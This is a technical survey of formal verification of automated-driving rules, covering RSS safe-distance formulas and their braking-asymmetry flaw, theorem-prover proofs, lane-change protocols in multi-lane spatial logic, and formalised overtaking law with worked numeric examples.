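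In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min, and the rear car must then carry out a "proper response". For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_accel. After that it must brake at b_min or more while the situation stays dangerous. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it must not move off again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds in this way never hits the car ahead. The gap must shrink to d_min before the cars can collide, and d_min is just large enough for the response to prevent a collision. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

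Hasuo separates this reasoning into a condition C and a response P, and gives the logical form that every RSS rule should have: whenever C is true, carrying out P from that moment leads to no collision. C may mention only present values, such as current speeds, so a program can evaluate it at once. It works like a precondition in program verification, where a proof shows that a program runs correctly from any state that satisfies the precondition.

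The implication depends on assumptions about the car ahead. In Hasuo's example, these are violated when a comet hits that car and stops it dead. More plausibly, the car might brake harder than b_max, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof then fails.

The proof also treats vehicles in pairs. The ego vehicle calculates the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each other car and takes the lowest of these values, which satisfies all the constraints. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up. If a front car also had to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and to brake for its own leader at the same time.

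### Collisions before the stop

Comparing stopping points is enough only if the follower brakes no harder than the leader. Suppose a lorry at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², and a car 10 m behind it at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² without delay. The lorry needs 50 m to stop and the car 56.25 m, so the formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 m. It therefore predicts that the car will stop 3.75 m short of the lorry, but the car hits the lorry after about 1.4 s, while both are still moving.

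While both are moving, the gap after t seconds is 10 − 10t + 2t².

| Time | Rear of the lorry | Front of the car | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 0 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 28 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| 2.5 s | 47.5 m | 50 m | −2.5 m |
| 3.75 s (car stops) | 56.9 m | 56.25 m | 0.6 m |
| 5 s (lorry stops) | 60 m | 56.25 m | 3.75 m |

A negative gap means that the car has passed through the lorry in the calculation. On a real road they collide after about 1.4 seconds, when the car is still 4.5 m/s faster. The gap is smallest at 2.5 seconds, when the speeds are equal, and by then the car has gained (v_r − v_f)²/(2(b_r − b_f)) = 12.5 m on the lorry. The true safe distance is therefore 12.5 m, twice the distance calculated from the stopping points.

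The RSS definition of a safe distance covers this case because it requires that the cars do not collide at any time. The formula for d_min is narrower because its proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Under that assumption, after the two speeds become equal, the leader is slower and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end. Hasuo lists this assumption with the parameters and calls it crucial.

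Koopman and colleagues found the missing case while modelling RSS for an outside check with Intel. They add a second distance for when the follower is faster at the end of the response time and has the better brakes, and take the larger of the two distances. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenarios, likewise examines the gap at the moment of equal speed. *Vision Zero* (2019) returns to the definition and lets an engineer specify any braking profile for each car. A distance is then safe if both cars, braking as specified, stop without colliding.

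Trying to make RSS less cautious can easily expose the flaw in the formula. If the engineer in the example had assumed that the lorry could brake at 8 m/s², the formula would have given a distance of 31.25 m, which is more than enough. The error appears when the engineer, knowing that lorries brake poorly, enters 4 m/s² instead.

### Five cases and a complete test

Rizaldi and colleagues cover both the case where the ego vehicle can brake harder than the one ahead and the reverse. In their model, the ego vehicle holds its speed during the response time. The group's earlier checker assumed an instant response and needed three cases. Allowing for a delay raises the number to five, distinguished by where the ego vehicle would stop if nothing were in its way.

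| Case | Where the ego vehicle would stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short of the leader's starting point | No collision |
| 2 | Beyond the leader's stopping point | Collision |
| 3 | Between those two points, but it has already passed the leader when the response time ends | Collision |
| 4 | Between those two points, and beyond the place the leader reaches by the end of the response time | Depends on the motion in between |
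| 5 | Between those two points, and short of that place | No collision |

The lorry and the car belong to case 4. In this case, the vehicles collide if and only if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the leader, the leader is slower when the response time ends, the ego vehicle would stop sooner, and the remaining gap is at most the square of the speed difference divided by twice the difference in deceleration.

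The checker first accepts any gap that is large enough for case 1 or case 5. For other gaps, it tests the first three conditions of case 4. If they hold, it compares the gap with the distance based on the moment of equal speed, which is the larger of the two distances. Otherwise, it uses the distance based on stopping points. If the car behind the lorry needs half a second to respond, the stopping points give 21.25 m and the moment of equal speed gives 23.5 m. The checker uses the larger distance here, so it rejects a gap of 22 m.

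Koopman and colleagues omit the condition about coming to rest sooner. If the lorry is travelling at only 5 m/s, it stops after 1.25 seconds, long before the car, so the speeds never become equal while both are moving. The distance based on stopping points, 53 m, is then correct. Koopman's rule as worded gives the larger value, 78 m, which is safe but longer than necessary.

A sound test can still require more distance than safety needs. For example, requiring the ego vehicle to keep its entire stopping distance at all times is sound, but at 30 m/s, with a one-second response and brakes of 8 m/s² on both cars, it means keeping 86 m where 30 m would be enough. Rizaldi's group proved in Isabelle that their test is also complete, which rules out this excess.

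### A proof that covers repeated decisions

The Isabelle proof covers a single emergency stop, but a real follower brakes, recovers, speeds up and closes in again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves RSS safe for any number of these cycles. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

The model is a small program that loops, checking the gap in each round. If the gap is safe, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. If it is not, the follower must carry out the proper response, while the leader may still brake as hard as b_max. Time then passes, and the cars move according to the equations of motion. The theorem has the form "if the initial conditions hold, then after every possible run of the loop the follower is still behind the leader".

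A loop can run any number of times, so the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each round preserves. Strauss and Mitsch's invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and would not stop beyond it if both braked now, the follower at b_min and the leader at b_max.

They also proved that the distance is minimal under their assumptions. If the cars start with any gap shorter than d_min, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. One assumption is again that b_min is smaller than b_max, so neither theorem covers the car behind the lorry. Rizaldi's checker handles that car but allows no acceleration during the response time.

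The same paper proves safety and minimality for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. It then translates the model into Python in steps that preserve the safety proof, if the rounding of decimal numbers is ignored. The paper leaves sideways motion for later work. The proofs about motion along the lane do not carry over easily, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can drift left and then right without stopping.

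All of these proofs take the current speeds as known. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated RSS for any finite number of cars. They noticed that the original computes the safe distance from exact current speeds, although cars observe each other with a delay, so their version uses delayed observations. It also keeps the required gap above a fixed minimum, whereas d_min can fall to zero when the leader is much faster. They found that none of the nine automatic verification tools they listed could express the resulting problems.

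### How much the parameters decide

The proofs hold for any parameter values that meet their assumptions, so they can't be used to choose among those values. For two cars at 30 m/s, the distances in published examples differ severalfold.

| Values | Response time | Acceleration | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The RSS example above | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
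| An example in Hasuo | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 70 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues | 1 s | none | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | none | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 11 m |

In these examples, braking affects the safe distance more than response time does. Cutting the response time in the first row to 0.3 seconds shortens the distance by 33 m, while keeping the one-second response and using the braking values from the last row shortens it by 63 m. In the last row, the two stopping distances differ by only 2 m, and the following vehicle travels the other 9 m during its response time.

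Assuming that the leader can brake hard makes the safe distance more cautious, but assuming the same of the ego vehicle makes it more optimistic. The 10 m/s² in the last row is slightly more than the acceleration of gravity, and Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than that. If the ego vehicle manages only 6 m/s² while the leader brakes at 10.5 m/s², the safe distance rises from 11 m to 41 m, so a car that passed the test at 12 m would still crash. Maierhofer's group lists these numbers as settings that the user can change, so the problem is with the chosen values rather than the formula.

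Assuming the worst case doesn't solve the problem either. If b_max were infinite, every car ahead would have to be treated as stationary, and the distance in the first row would grow to 159 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the values, because these values determine what road users may assume about one another. They could differ for robots and humans, and for wet and icy roads.

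Koopman and colleagues show how much conditions can change a vehicle's braking ability. Worn tyres, overheated brakes or a puddle reduce braking, and in a tight bend the tyres have less grip left for slowing down. A downhill slope also counteracts the brakes. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a 10% downhill grade leaves no net braking, so no distance behind a stopped car is safe. Braking ability can also change during a stop, for example when the leader has braked on dry road and the follower then reaches ice.

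They propose dividing the conditions in which a car operates into small regions with strict limits on friction, slope and the like, and proving the distance safe in each region separately. The car can then follow closely on a dry, level road and drop back elsewhere. It remains uncertain whether the car has correctly recognised its region, and they prefer to confine all the probabilities to that question instead of including them in the distance formula.

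Standards have settled only part of this. People have advocated RSS in standardisation efforts, among which Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846. The 2022 standard lists what a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard another vehicle may brake, but it doesn't set the values. UN Regulation 157 does set values at low speeds. Its original 2021 text requires a lane-keeping system at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, behind the car ahead. At that speed, the values in the first row of the table give 44 m and those in the last row give less than 6 m. National traffic rules also apply.

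### When the response time changes during the drive

A car can run part of its driving software on an external computer, which saves energy and computing power on board but adds the delay of a radio link. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adapts RSS to a car whose response time depends on where its path planner runs.

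The delay was measured in 500 simulation runs by making an object appear in front of a car and timing the reaction. The response time was at most 0.319 seconds in 99% of cases with the planner on board, and at most 0.450 seconds with the planner running remotely. Switching back to the on-board planner took another 0.054 seconds if the car had prepared for it, or 0.096 seconds if it had not.

These numbers define three states for a car that is using the remote planner. The state is safe if the gap is long enough for the remote response time. It is "guarded" if the gap is too short for that but long enough for the car to switch back to the local planner and then respond. Otherwise it is dangerous. With Hasuo's example values for acceleration and braking, and both cars at 30 m/s, the limits are about 77 m and 73 m. Between them, the car keeps using the remote planner but activates the local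 one. Below 73 m, it switches to the local planner and performs the proper response.

In eight test drives on public roads in Ulm, the situation went from guarded back to safe seven times, so the car avoided a needless switch. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous, by which time the local planner was ready. Four times it went directly from safe to dangerous, which can happen when the gap shrinks quickly because the guarded band is only a few metres wide. For these drives, the researchers had added 0.3 seconds to the response times to make critical situations easier to provoke.

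In simulation, the method reduced the time that cars spent in dangerous situations while using the remote planner. This result partly follows from the choice of measure, since the researchers measured danger with the same RSS rules that the method enforces. The 99% figure also fits badly with the proof, which needs an upper limit that the response time never exceeds. Dehler and colleagues estimate that a system running ten cycles per second will exceed their limit about once every ten seconds, and argue that the next cycle will very likely be fast enough. That argument is reasonable for isolated delays, but they also report that dense traffic slows such systems, so several slow cycles could follow one another just when the gaps are short.

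### Rule R_G1 and the car that cuts in

The interstate rules of Maierhofer and colleagues contain the safe distance as rule R_G1. Written out with their value of three seconds, it requires that at all times, for every other vehicle o:

in same lane(ego, o) ∧ in front of(ego, o) ∧ ¬once[0, 3 s](cut in(o, ego) ∧ previously ¬cut in(o, ego)) ⇒ keeps safe distance(ego, o)

"Previously" refers to the state one step earlier. The expression in the inner brackets is therefore true only at the step where a cut-in begins, and the ego vehicle has three seconds from that step to restore the gap. Without "previously", the exception would last for the whole cut-in plus three seconds, so a car that straddled the lane line for 10 seconds would suspend the rule for 13 seconds.

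Vehicle o is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, shares a lane with the ego vehicle, and points towards the ego vehicle's side. The three seconds start when o first touches the ego vehicle's lane, so a slow lane change can use up much of that time before o is fully in the lane. The predicate has no minimum angle, so if a car straddling the lane line points slightly towards the ego vehicle, then away and then back, each return counts as a new cut-in and starts another three seconds.

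Whether three seconds are enough again depends on the parameters. Suppose a car cuts in 5 m ahead, with both vehicles at 30 m/s, and keeps its speed. With Maierhofer's values, the ego vehicle needs a gap of at most 11 m, which it can reach within that time by braking at 0.5 m/s². With the first set of RSS values, it would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s² from the first instant. Braking reduces the required distance faster than it opens the gap, because the required distance depends on the square of the follower's speed.

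During the recovery, RSS requires the follower to brake once the response time is over, whereas R_G1 requires only that the gap is safe after three seconds. In the meantime, R_G1 would permit the ego vehicle to accelerate, or even to hit the car that cut in, so a specification that uses it needs a separate rule against collisions. The exception applies only when another vehicle cuts in. If the ego vehicle itself moves in too close behind another vehicle, it breaks the rule at once.

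Maierhofer's group found that more than a third of the recorded drivers they checked broke R_G1, even with these lenient settings. Vehicles in platoons follow even more closely, and justifying those shorter gaps requires other assumptions.

### Following on a grid

HSTL has cells in place of distances, and "safe follow" is one of the examples with which Tulcan and colleagues demonstrate it. With □ for "always", ⊗ for the weak "next" and B for the car ahead, the formula is

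@ego ¬Back true
∧ □ @B ↓w ⊗ @B (w ∨ Back w)
∧ □ @ego ↓v ⊗ @ego ((¬B ∧ Back v) ∨ (v ∧ Front B))

The first line places the ego vehicle in the rearmost row. The second lets B stay where it is or advance by one cell at each step. Under the third, the ego vehicle either has advanced by one cell and is not in B's cell, or has stayed put and B is directly in front of it.

In a single-lane example, the ego vehicle starts in row 1 and B starts in row 3. If B waits, the ego vehicle must advance to row 2, because it may stay in place only when B is in the next cell. If B then moves to row 4, the ego vehicle must move to row 3 in the same step. When B stops, the ego vehicle also stops.

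The formula ensures that the ego vehicle and B never share a cell after the first state, but a trace may still begin with both in the same cell. Adding the property "always, at ego, not B" excludes this case.

As a distance rule, the formula is nearly the opposite of RSS. The ego vehicle reacts to B's move within the same step, so its response time is effectively zero, and it can go from full speed to a standstill between two states. Once it reaches the cell behind B, it must stay there for the rest of the trace, so a careful driver who left one cell free would violate "safe follow".

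This may be acceptable in a high-level plan if the software that carries it out adds the missing distance. HSTL can also express a fixed gap. With cells 30 m long, the formula □ @ego [Front]⁴ ¬B keeps the next four cells free of B. This guarantees a gap of at least 120 m, which is more than the 103 m needed in the RSS example. The third line of "safe follow" would then have to be removed, because it forces the ego vehicle to close the gap whenever B pauses. The required gap would also stay at four cells at every speed.

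## Changing lanes without a collision

While a car stays in its lane, it can avoid a collision by keeping enough distance from the car ahead. A car that changes lanes moves into space that another driver may be using or about to enter, so it also needs room behind it, and the drivers need a way to settle who goes first. Overtaking usually includes two lane changes, and merging from a slip road or joining a platoon from the next lane includes one, so proofs about all three can reuse one about changing lanes.

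### Claim, check, reserve

Hilscher and colleagues describe the lane change as an automaton with four states and a clock, and every car runs a copy of it. The automaton uses the claims and reservations of MLSL. Its central formula is the potential-collision check:

pc(c) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

This is true if, somewhere in the view, the ego vehicle's claim overlaps a reservation or a claim of another car c.

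| State | What the car holds | How it leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | A reservation in one lane | It claims a neighbouring lane, if there is one |
| Claiming | The reservation and a claim | If pc is true for some car, it withdraws the claim and goes back to driving. Otherwise it starts its clock and is ready |
| Ready | The same, for at most a time t_o | If pc becomes true for some car, it withdraws the claim. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation |
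| Moving across | Reservations in both lanes, for a time t_lc | It gives up the old lane and is driving again |

A claim is harmless by itself because the car has not moved sideways yet. Read literally, the automaton lets the car withdraw its claim only if a potential collision appears, and otherwise requires it to reserve the lane before t_o runs out. The car also keeps both lanes reserved for the whole of t_lc, even if it has crossed the line sooner.

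The notation for the last step differs between papers. In the 2011 paper, the action wd r(C, n) leaves car C with only lane n. In *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers* (Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues, 2017), wd-r(n) means giving up lane n. An engineer who read the older automaton with the newer meaning would make the car give up the lane it had just entered.

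### Why reservations stay apart

The safety property is that no two cars' reservations overlap:

Safe ≡ ∀c, d: c ≠ d ⇒ ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

The proof is by induction over transitions. It assumes that the traffic is safe after some number of steps and shows that the next step cannot make it unsafe. Claiming a lane, withdrawing a claim and giving up a lane add no reserved space. Time passing and changes of acceleration could make two reservations in the same lane overlap, but the proof assumes that cars keep enough distance to prevent this. That leaves only the step in which a car turns its claim into a reservation.

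For this step, Hilscher and colleagues use their Reservation Lemma, by which the ego vehicle's new reservation covers exactly the space that its old reservation and claim covered together. If the new reservation overlapped another car's, that car's reservation would already have overlapped either the ego vehicle's old reservation or its claim. The first is impossible because the traffic was safe before the step, and the second because the check had just found no potential collision. The argument involves only two cars at a time, so it holds for any number of cars.

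It rests on these assumptions:

- The traffic starts in a safe state.
- Every car has a distance controller that keeps reservations apart as time passes and as cars speed up or slow down.
- Every car follows the protocol, so a single driver who swings across without signalling is outside the proof.
- Every car perceives all claims and the full reservations of the cars in its view, and the view covers the longest possible stopping distance.

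On a real road, the proof also requires reservations long enough to include the distance a car travels during its response time, which is 30 m at 30 m/s if the car takes one second to respond.

The first proof of the lemma was informal, and Linker and Hilscher later derived it within a formal proof system. Linker, in *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL*, then had Isabelle check the whole safety theorem, in a proof of roughly 200 lines. This version replaces the automaton with two constraints. One requires every car to keep its distance, and the other is

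LC ≡ G ∀d: (∃c: pcc(c, d)) → □r(d) ⊥

Here G means "after any sequence of transitions", pcc(c, d) is the potential-collision check for a car d against a car c, and □r(d) ⊥ means that d cannot make a reservation, because ⊥ (false) would have to hold afterwards. Together, these mean that d cannot make a reservation while a potential collision exists. The theorem therefore covers every controller that obeys the two constraints, whatever its states and clocks.

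The theorem assumes that all cars are safe at the start, so it would hold vacuously if a mistake made the definition of safety impossible to satisfy. Writing "and" instead of "if … then" would do this, because c and d can name the same car.

### Two cars and one gap

*Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (Schwammberger, 2018) tests the protocol on a four-lane road. Car A occupies positions 10 to 15 in lane 2, and car B occupies 12 to 17 in lane 0. Both want to move into lane 1, where their claims overlap between 12 and 15.

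Suppose A claims the lane and B does the same a moment later. If A checks first, it finds the overlap and withdraws its claim. When B checks, A's claim is gone, so B reserves the lane. If A claims the lane again, its claim overlaps B's reservation and A has to withdraw.

If each car can see reservations but not claims, the check shrinks to ⟨cl(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩, and both cars pass it because no car has reserved lane 1 yet. The outcome depends on whether two cars can act at the same instant.

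| | One car acts at a time | Both cars act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claims visible | The first to check withdraws and the other goes | Both withdraw |
| Only reservations visible | A reserves, B's claim now overlaps A's reservation, and B withdraws | Both reserve, and their reservations overlap from 12 to 15 |

The 2011 model lets only one car act at a time. Linker points out that comparing claims with other claims is unnecessary in that model, but keeps traffic safe even if cars can make reservations simultaneously. Bochmann and colleagues examine models with and without this restriction and report "more intricate safety risks" when cars act at the same time.

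Real cars are closer to the second kind, because information takes time to arrive. If B learns of A's reservation 0.2 seconds late, it can reserve the lane in the meantime, with the same result as if both had acted at once. Learning of claims late is also dangerous, because two cars could each claim the lane, check it and reserve it within those 0.2 seconds. The 2011 automaton limits how long a car can hold a claim before reserving but sets no minimum, so an engineer would have to add one that exceeds the delay.

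### When a car sees only the bodies of other cars

A car's sensors can measure another vehicle's length but not its braking distance. Suppose vehicle B occupies positions 0 to 5 in the target lane and needs 40 units to brake, so its reservation runs to 45. The ego vehicle, in the adjacent lane, claims the space in the target lane from 30 onwards. It perceives 25 units of free road behind its claim, but B's reservation overlaps the claim by 15 units.

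For this case, Hilscher and colleagues add a helper, a car behind the ego vehicle in the target lane. The ego vehicle broadcasts a request, and the helper evaluates ⟨re(ego) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(c)⟩ from its own view. Here "ego" refers to the helper and c to the requesting car. The helper has access to its own braking distance. If the formula is true and the helper is not changing lane, it accepts the request and rejects others until the manoeuvre is over. In the example the formula is false, so B does not accept and the ego vehicle eventually withdraws its claim. If the ego vehicle detects no car behind it in the target lane, it may change lane without a helper, since its view is long enough to contain any car whose reservation could reach it.

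Linker repeated the Isabelle proof with these weaker sensors. The original theorem still held, because it evaluates every reservation through the sensors of a single car, but it no longer guaranteed safety. Linker also proved that in some situations one car perceives no overlap anywhere, while the car behind it, which knows its own braking distance, perceives one.

The repair uses an operator @c, which evaluates a formula from the view of car c. A car may now reserve a lane only if neither its own view nor the other car's view contains a potential collision. Cars have to exchange information to implement this rule, as they do in the helper protocol.

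### Making sure that someone changes lane

The safety property also holds on a motorway where no car ever changes lane. If no car makes a claim, the one dangerous step in the induction never happens. A controller with a faulty check that always reports a potential collision would therefore still be proved safe.

Schwammberger looked for this kind of failure with UPPAAL, a model checker for automata with clocks. Besides A and B, the model contains a third car, E, which is far enough ahead to change lane freely. All cars drive at the same constant speed, so the gaps along the road never change and the results concern only the protocol. Model checking confirmed that reservations never overlap and that the system never deadlocks.

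The next property was liveness, which requires that at least one car eventually changes lane in every trace. The original controller failed it. UPPAAL found a trace in which A and B claim lane 1 and withdraw again infinitely often without any time passing, so E never gets a turn. Schwammberger fixed this by making a car hold each claim for a fixed time before acting on the check. Holding the claim for longer than the communication delay also removes the danger from late claims.

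E could now always change lane, but A and B could still block each other forever by claiming lane 1 at the same time. A second fix added a state in which a car waits 1 to 4 time units, and UPPAAL then confirmed that A and B no longer block each other permanently. The new controller is still not fair, because one car's claims may succeed far more often than the other's.

These results come from checking particular road layouts. Schwammberger checked layouts with up to 16 lanes without trouble, but adding a fourth car raised the time for one liveness check from under 3 seconds to 1,025 seconds, and with a fifth car UPPAAL did not finish within a day.

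### Agreeing on plans in advance

The lane-change automaton checks only the present situation. *Time for Traffic Manoeuvres* (Bischopink and Olderog, 2023) extends the check to the near future. A car announces what it plans to do up to a certain time, and the surrounding cars check the plan against their own safety and timing rules. The car may change lane only if all the surrounding cars accept the plan.

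In this first version, a car guessed a plan, which could violate even the car's own rules. In the follow-up by Bischopink, each car proposes only plans that satisfy its own rules. A central computer, for example at the roadside, looks for a combination that all the cars can drive within their limits of speed and acceleration, and sends each car its part. If no such combination exists, some car will miss a deadline, but the cars can still avoid a collision because each has reserved enough road to stop.

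If five cars propose ten plans each, the search has 100,000 combinations to check. The computer can check them in parallel, but Bischopink leaves open whether this would be fast enough for cars on a motorway.

### Free space in metres

Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, take a different approach that needs no claims and no messages. For each lane they compute the free space, meaning the positions that are at a safe distance both from the vehicle behind (f) and from the vehicle ahead (l):

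S(t) = {d : d_f(t) + safe_f(t) < d < d_l(t) − safe_l(t)}

A lane change is safe if the ego vehicle is in the free space of the old lane for as long as any part of it is there, and in the free space of the new lane from the moment it first enters:

∀t ∈ T_old: d_ego(t) ∈ S_old(t) ∧ ∀t ∈ T_new: d_ego(t) ∈ S_new(t)

While the car straddles the line, both conditions apply.

The safe distance to the vehicle ahead is the same as in the rules for safe following. For the distance behind, Pek and colleagues assume that the following driver may accelerate until the lane change is complete, because no rule specifies when a driver must react to a merging car. This is a worse case than a steady speed.

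If three cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and each can brake at 8 m/s² with a response time of one second, the ego vehicle needs 30 m ahead of it. If the lane change takes three seconds and the car behind has a maximum acceleration of 8 m/s², that car can reach 33.6 m/s under the engine model. It gains 5.5 m on the ego vehicle and then needs a safe distance of 48 m, so the gap behind must be about 53 m at the start. Including 5 m for the ego vehicle, the gap in the target lane must total about 88 m.

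Under MLSL the same lane change takes about 178 m if each reservation covers the response time, because a reservation contains a car's entire stopping distance.

The two approaches also place different demands on other drivers. Pek and colleagues criticise the MLSL approach because a vehicle has to use the controller covered by the proof, although Linker's constraints relax this. Their own method works among human drivers, but it assumes that the vehicles ahead and behind stay in their lanes. They treat a car that merges into the same gap from the opposite side, like A or B above, as misbehaving. The ego vehicle then looks for a braking manoeuvre that returns it to a free space within a set time, but there may not be one. In that case, the method guarantees only, as a matter of liability, that if the ego vehicle kept to the free space and a collision still happens, someone else broke the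 rules.

### Swerving or braking

A free neighbouring lane can also serve as an escape route. Pek and colleagues let the ego vehicle come closer to the car ahead than the safe distance if the ego vehicle could still swerve into the next lane when that car brakes. They calculate the swerve time by treating the ego vehicle as a point accelerating sideways. For a lane 3.7 m wide and a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the swerve takes 1.4 seconds, plus the time to react. But the point reaches the middle of the new lane still moving sideways at 5.4 m/s. If it also had to stop moving sideways there, the swerve would take 1.9 seconds, plus the time to react.

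De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, use a more realistic model, in which the car must steer and finish aligned with the new lane. They add swerving to RSS as an alternative to braking. For a stationary obstacle, swerving needs less distance than braking at speeds above about 8 m/s (29 km/h). For a moving vehicle ahead, swerving cuts the required distance by 28–64% at 15 m/s and by 65–79% at 20 m/s, depending on that vehicle's speed.

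Swerving takes less distance than braking at high speed because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while a swerve takes a similar time at any speed, so its length grows roughly in proportion to speed. The speed above which swerving is shorter depends heavily on how hard the car may brake. As a rough estimate, a two-second swerve at speed v covers 2v metres and braking at rate b covers v²/(2b), so the two distances are equal at v = 4b. This gives 8 m/s for the gentle 2 m/s² that De Iaco and colleagues allow, but 32 m/s (115 km/h) for a car that brakes at 8 m/s².

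The calculation assumes that the car does not brake and swerve at the same time, and that the next lane or the shoulder is free. An emergency leaves no time to claim the lane, wait and check, so a car that follows at the shorter distance must already have confirmed that the lane beside it is free. Pek and colleagues prefer braking whenever the car cannot confirm this.

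## Overtaking as a sequence of phases

The legal requirements for the second lane change in an overtaking manoeuvre depend on the first. A formula must therefore define exactly when overtaking starts and ends, and these definitions determine which drivers the rule covers.

### Four time points

Rizaldi and colleagues divide overtaking at four moments, defined by the ego vehicle's position relative to the lane lines. The last column gives the times from their two-lane worked example.

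| Time point | Ego vehicle | Lane detection returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Touches the line to the left lane | Boundary 1 | 0.8 s |
| t2 | Is completely in the left lane | Lane 1 | 1.8 s |
| t3 | Touches the line again | Boundary 1 | 7.3 s |
| t4 | Is completely back in the right lane | Lane 0 | 8.4 s |

The lane-detection function treats the car as a rectangle and numbers lanes and boundaries from the right, starting at 0, so lane 0 lies between boundaries 0 and 1. It returns a lane if all four of the rectangle's corners are inside that lane and none of its edges crosses a boundary. The second condition matters in bends, where an edge can cross a curved boundary even though both its ends are inside the lane. If no lane contains the whole rectangle, the function returns the boundaries that the rectangle crosses, or "outside" if it crosses none.

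A second function steps through the run while the car is in its original lane n. It takes t1 as the step at which lane detection returns boundary n + 1, and t2 as the first later step at which the car is completely in lane n + 1. A mirror image of this search finds t3 and t4. The group proved in Isabelle that if the search returns t1 and t2, the car was completely in lane n at every step before t1 and on the boundary at every step from t1 until t2. The printed theorem does not guarantee that the search finds every lane change.

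No other vehicle appears in this definition. A driver who moves left on an empty road and returns a minute later has "overtaken".

If the search finds t1 and t2 but no return, it discards both and starts again from the new lane. Under this definition, a driver who pulls out just in front of a fast car and then stays in the left lane never begins to overtake, so the rule about endangering the car behind holds vacuously. The definition also works only in hindsight. In the example, a monitor could not detect until 8.4 s that overtaking had begun at 0.8 s. This is acceptable for a recording or a complete planned trajectory, but a monitor that runs during the drive needs a definition that does not depend on the return.

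### Three sentences of law as three formulas

§ 5(4) StVO contains three requirements, and Rizaldi's group writes one LTL formula for each, where □ means "always".

| Legal wording | Reading | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No following road user shall be "endangered" | Safe distance to the vehicle behind in the fast lane | □(begin-overtaking ⇒ sd-rear) |
| Return to the right lane "as soon as possible" | Return at the moment when the gap is large enough | □(merging ⇔ safe-to-return) |
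| The overtaken road user shall not be "obstructed" | Safe distance to the overtaken vehicle | □(finish-overtaking ⇒ sd-rear) |

The predicate *begin-overtaking* is true from t1 until t2, *finish-overtaking* is true from t3 until t4, and *merging* is true only at t3. Both *sd-rear* and *safe-to-return* call the group's safe-distance checker, which now treats the ego vehicle as the car in front.

The third formula is based on a legal analysis in which a driver returning to the original lane must not force others to brake. The analysis sets no fixed distance, since the safe distance depends on the road surface and both vehicles' speeds.

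The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of *sd-rear*. In the list of predicates, it means a safe distance to the rear vehicle "on all lanes". In the definition through the checker, it concerns the vehicle in the left lane, while *safe-to-return* concerns the one in the right lane. Under the second description, the third formula would check the distance to a car following in the fast lane but not to the overtaken vehicle, which is the one the law protects.

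### The run that broke the second rule

In the worked example, the ego vehicle starts at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), 19 m behind a slower car at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). A third car in the left lane starts 25 m behind the ego vehicle at 16.7 m/s. These distances are between matching points on the cars, which are each 4.8 m long. All three can brake at 8 m/s² and have a response time of one second. An existing motion planner produced the ego vehicle's path. According to the monitor, the path satisfied the first and third rules but broke the second.

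Approximate figures, which assume that the ego vehicle keeps its initial speed, show why. When it pulls out, the gap to the car behind is 20.2 m and the safe distance is 16.7 m, so the first rule holds. Returning in front of the slower car requires a gap of only 1.4 m, because the ego vehicle is faster and would need more road to stop. The ego vehicle has this gap after about 4.5 s but does not touch the line until 7.3 s. For nearly three seconds, *safe-to-return* is true and *merging* is false, which violates the "if and only if" condition. At 7.3 s the gap to the overtaken car is about 17 m, so the third rule holds under either description of *sd-rear*, and the example does not show which one the code uses.

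A quicker return would also have broken the rule. If the ego vehicle touches the line at the first step at which the gap is large enough, then one step later the gap is still large enough but *merging* is already false again. The second rule also conflicts with the third. While the ego vehicle crosses back, the third rule (read as the law intends) requires a safe distance to the overtaken vehicle, but the second forbids one at any step after t3. Both can hold only if the crossing takes a single time step.

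Rizaldi and colleagues trace the failure to the "if" half of the formula and weaken the rule to

□(merging ⇒ safe-to-return)

The run satisfies this version. It forbids returning too early but no longer requires the driver to return at all, so "as soon as possible" has disappeared from the specification. The group notes that signal temporal logic could relax the "if" half by allowing a certain time. With *passing* for the interval from t2 to t3, such a rule could be

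□(passing ∧ safe-to-return ⇒ eventually[0, 3 s] merging)

The run would satisfy this with a limit of three seconds but violate it with a limit of two. A driver who never returns would still not violate it, because the search finds no overtaking without t3.

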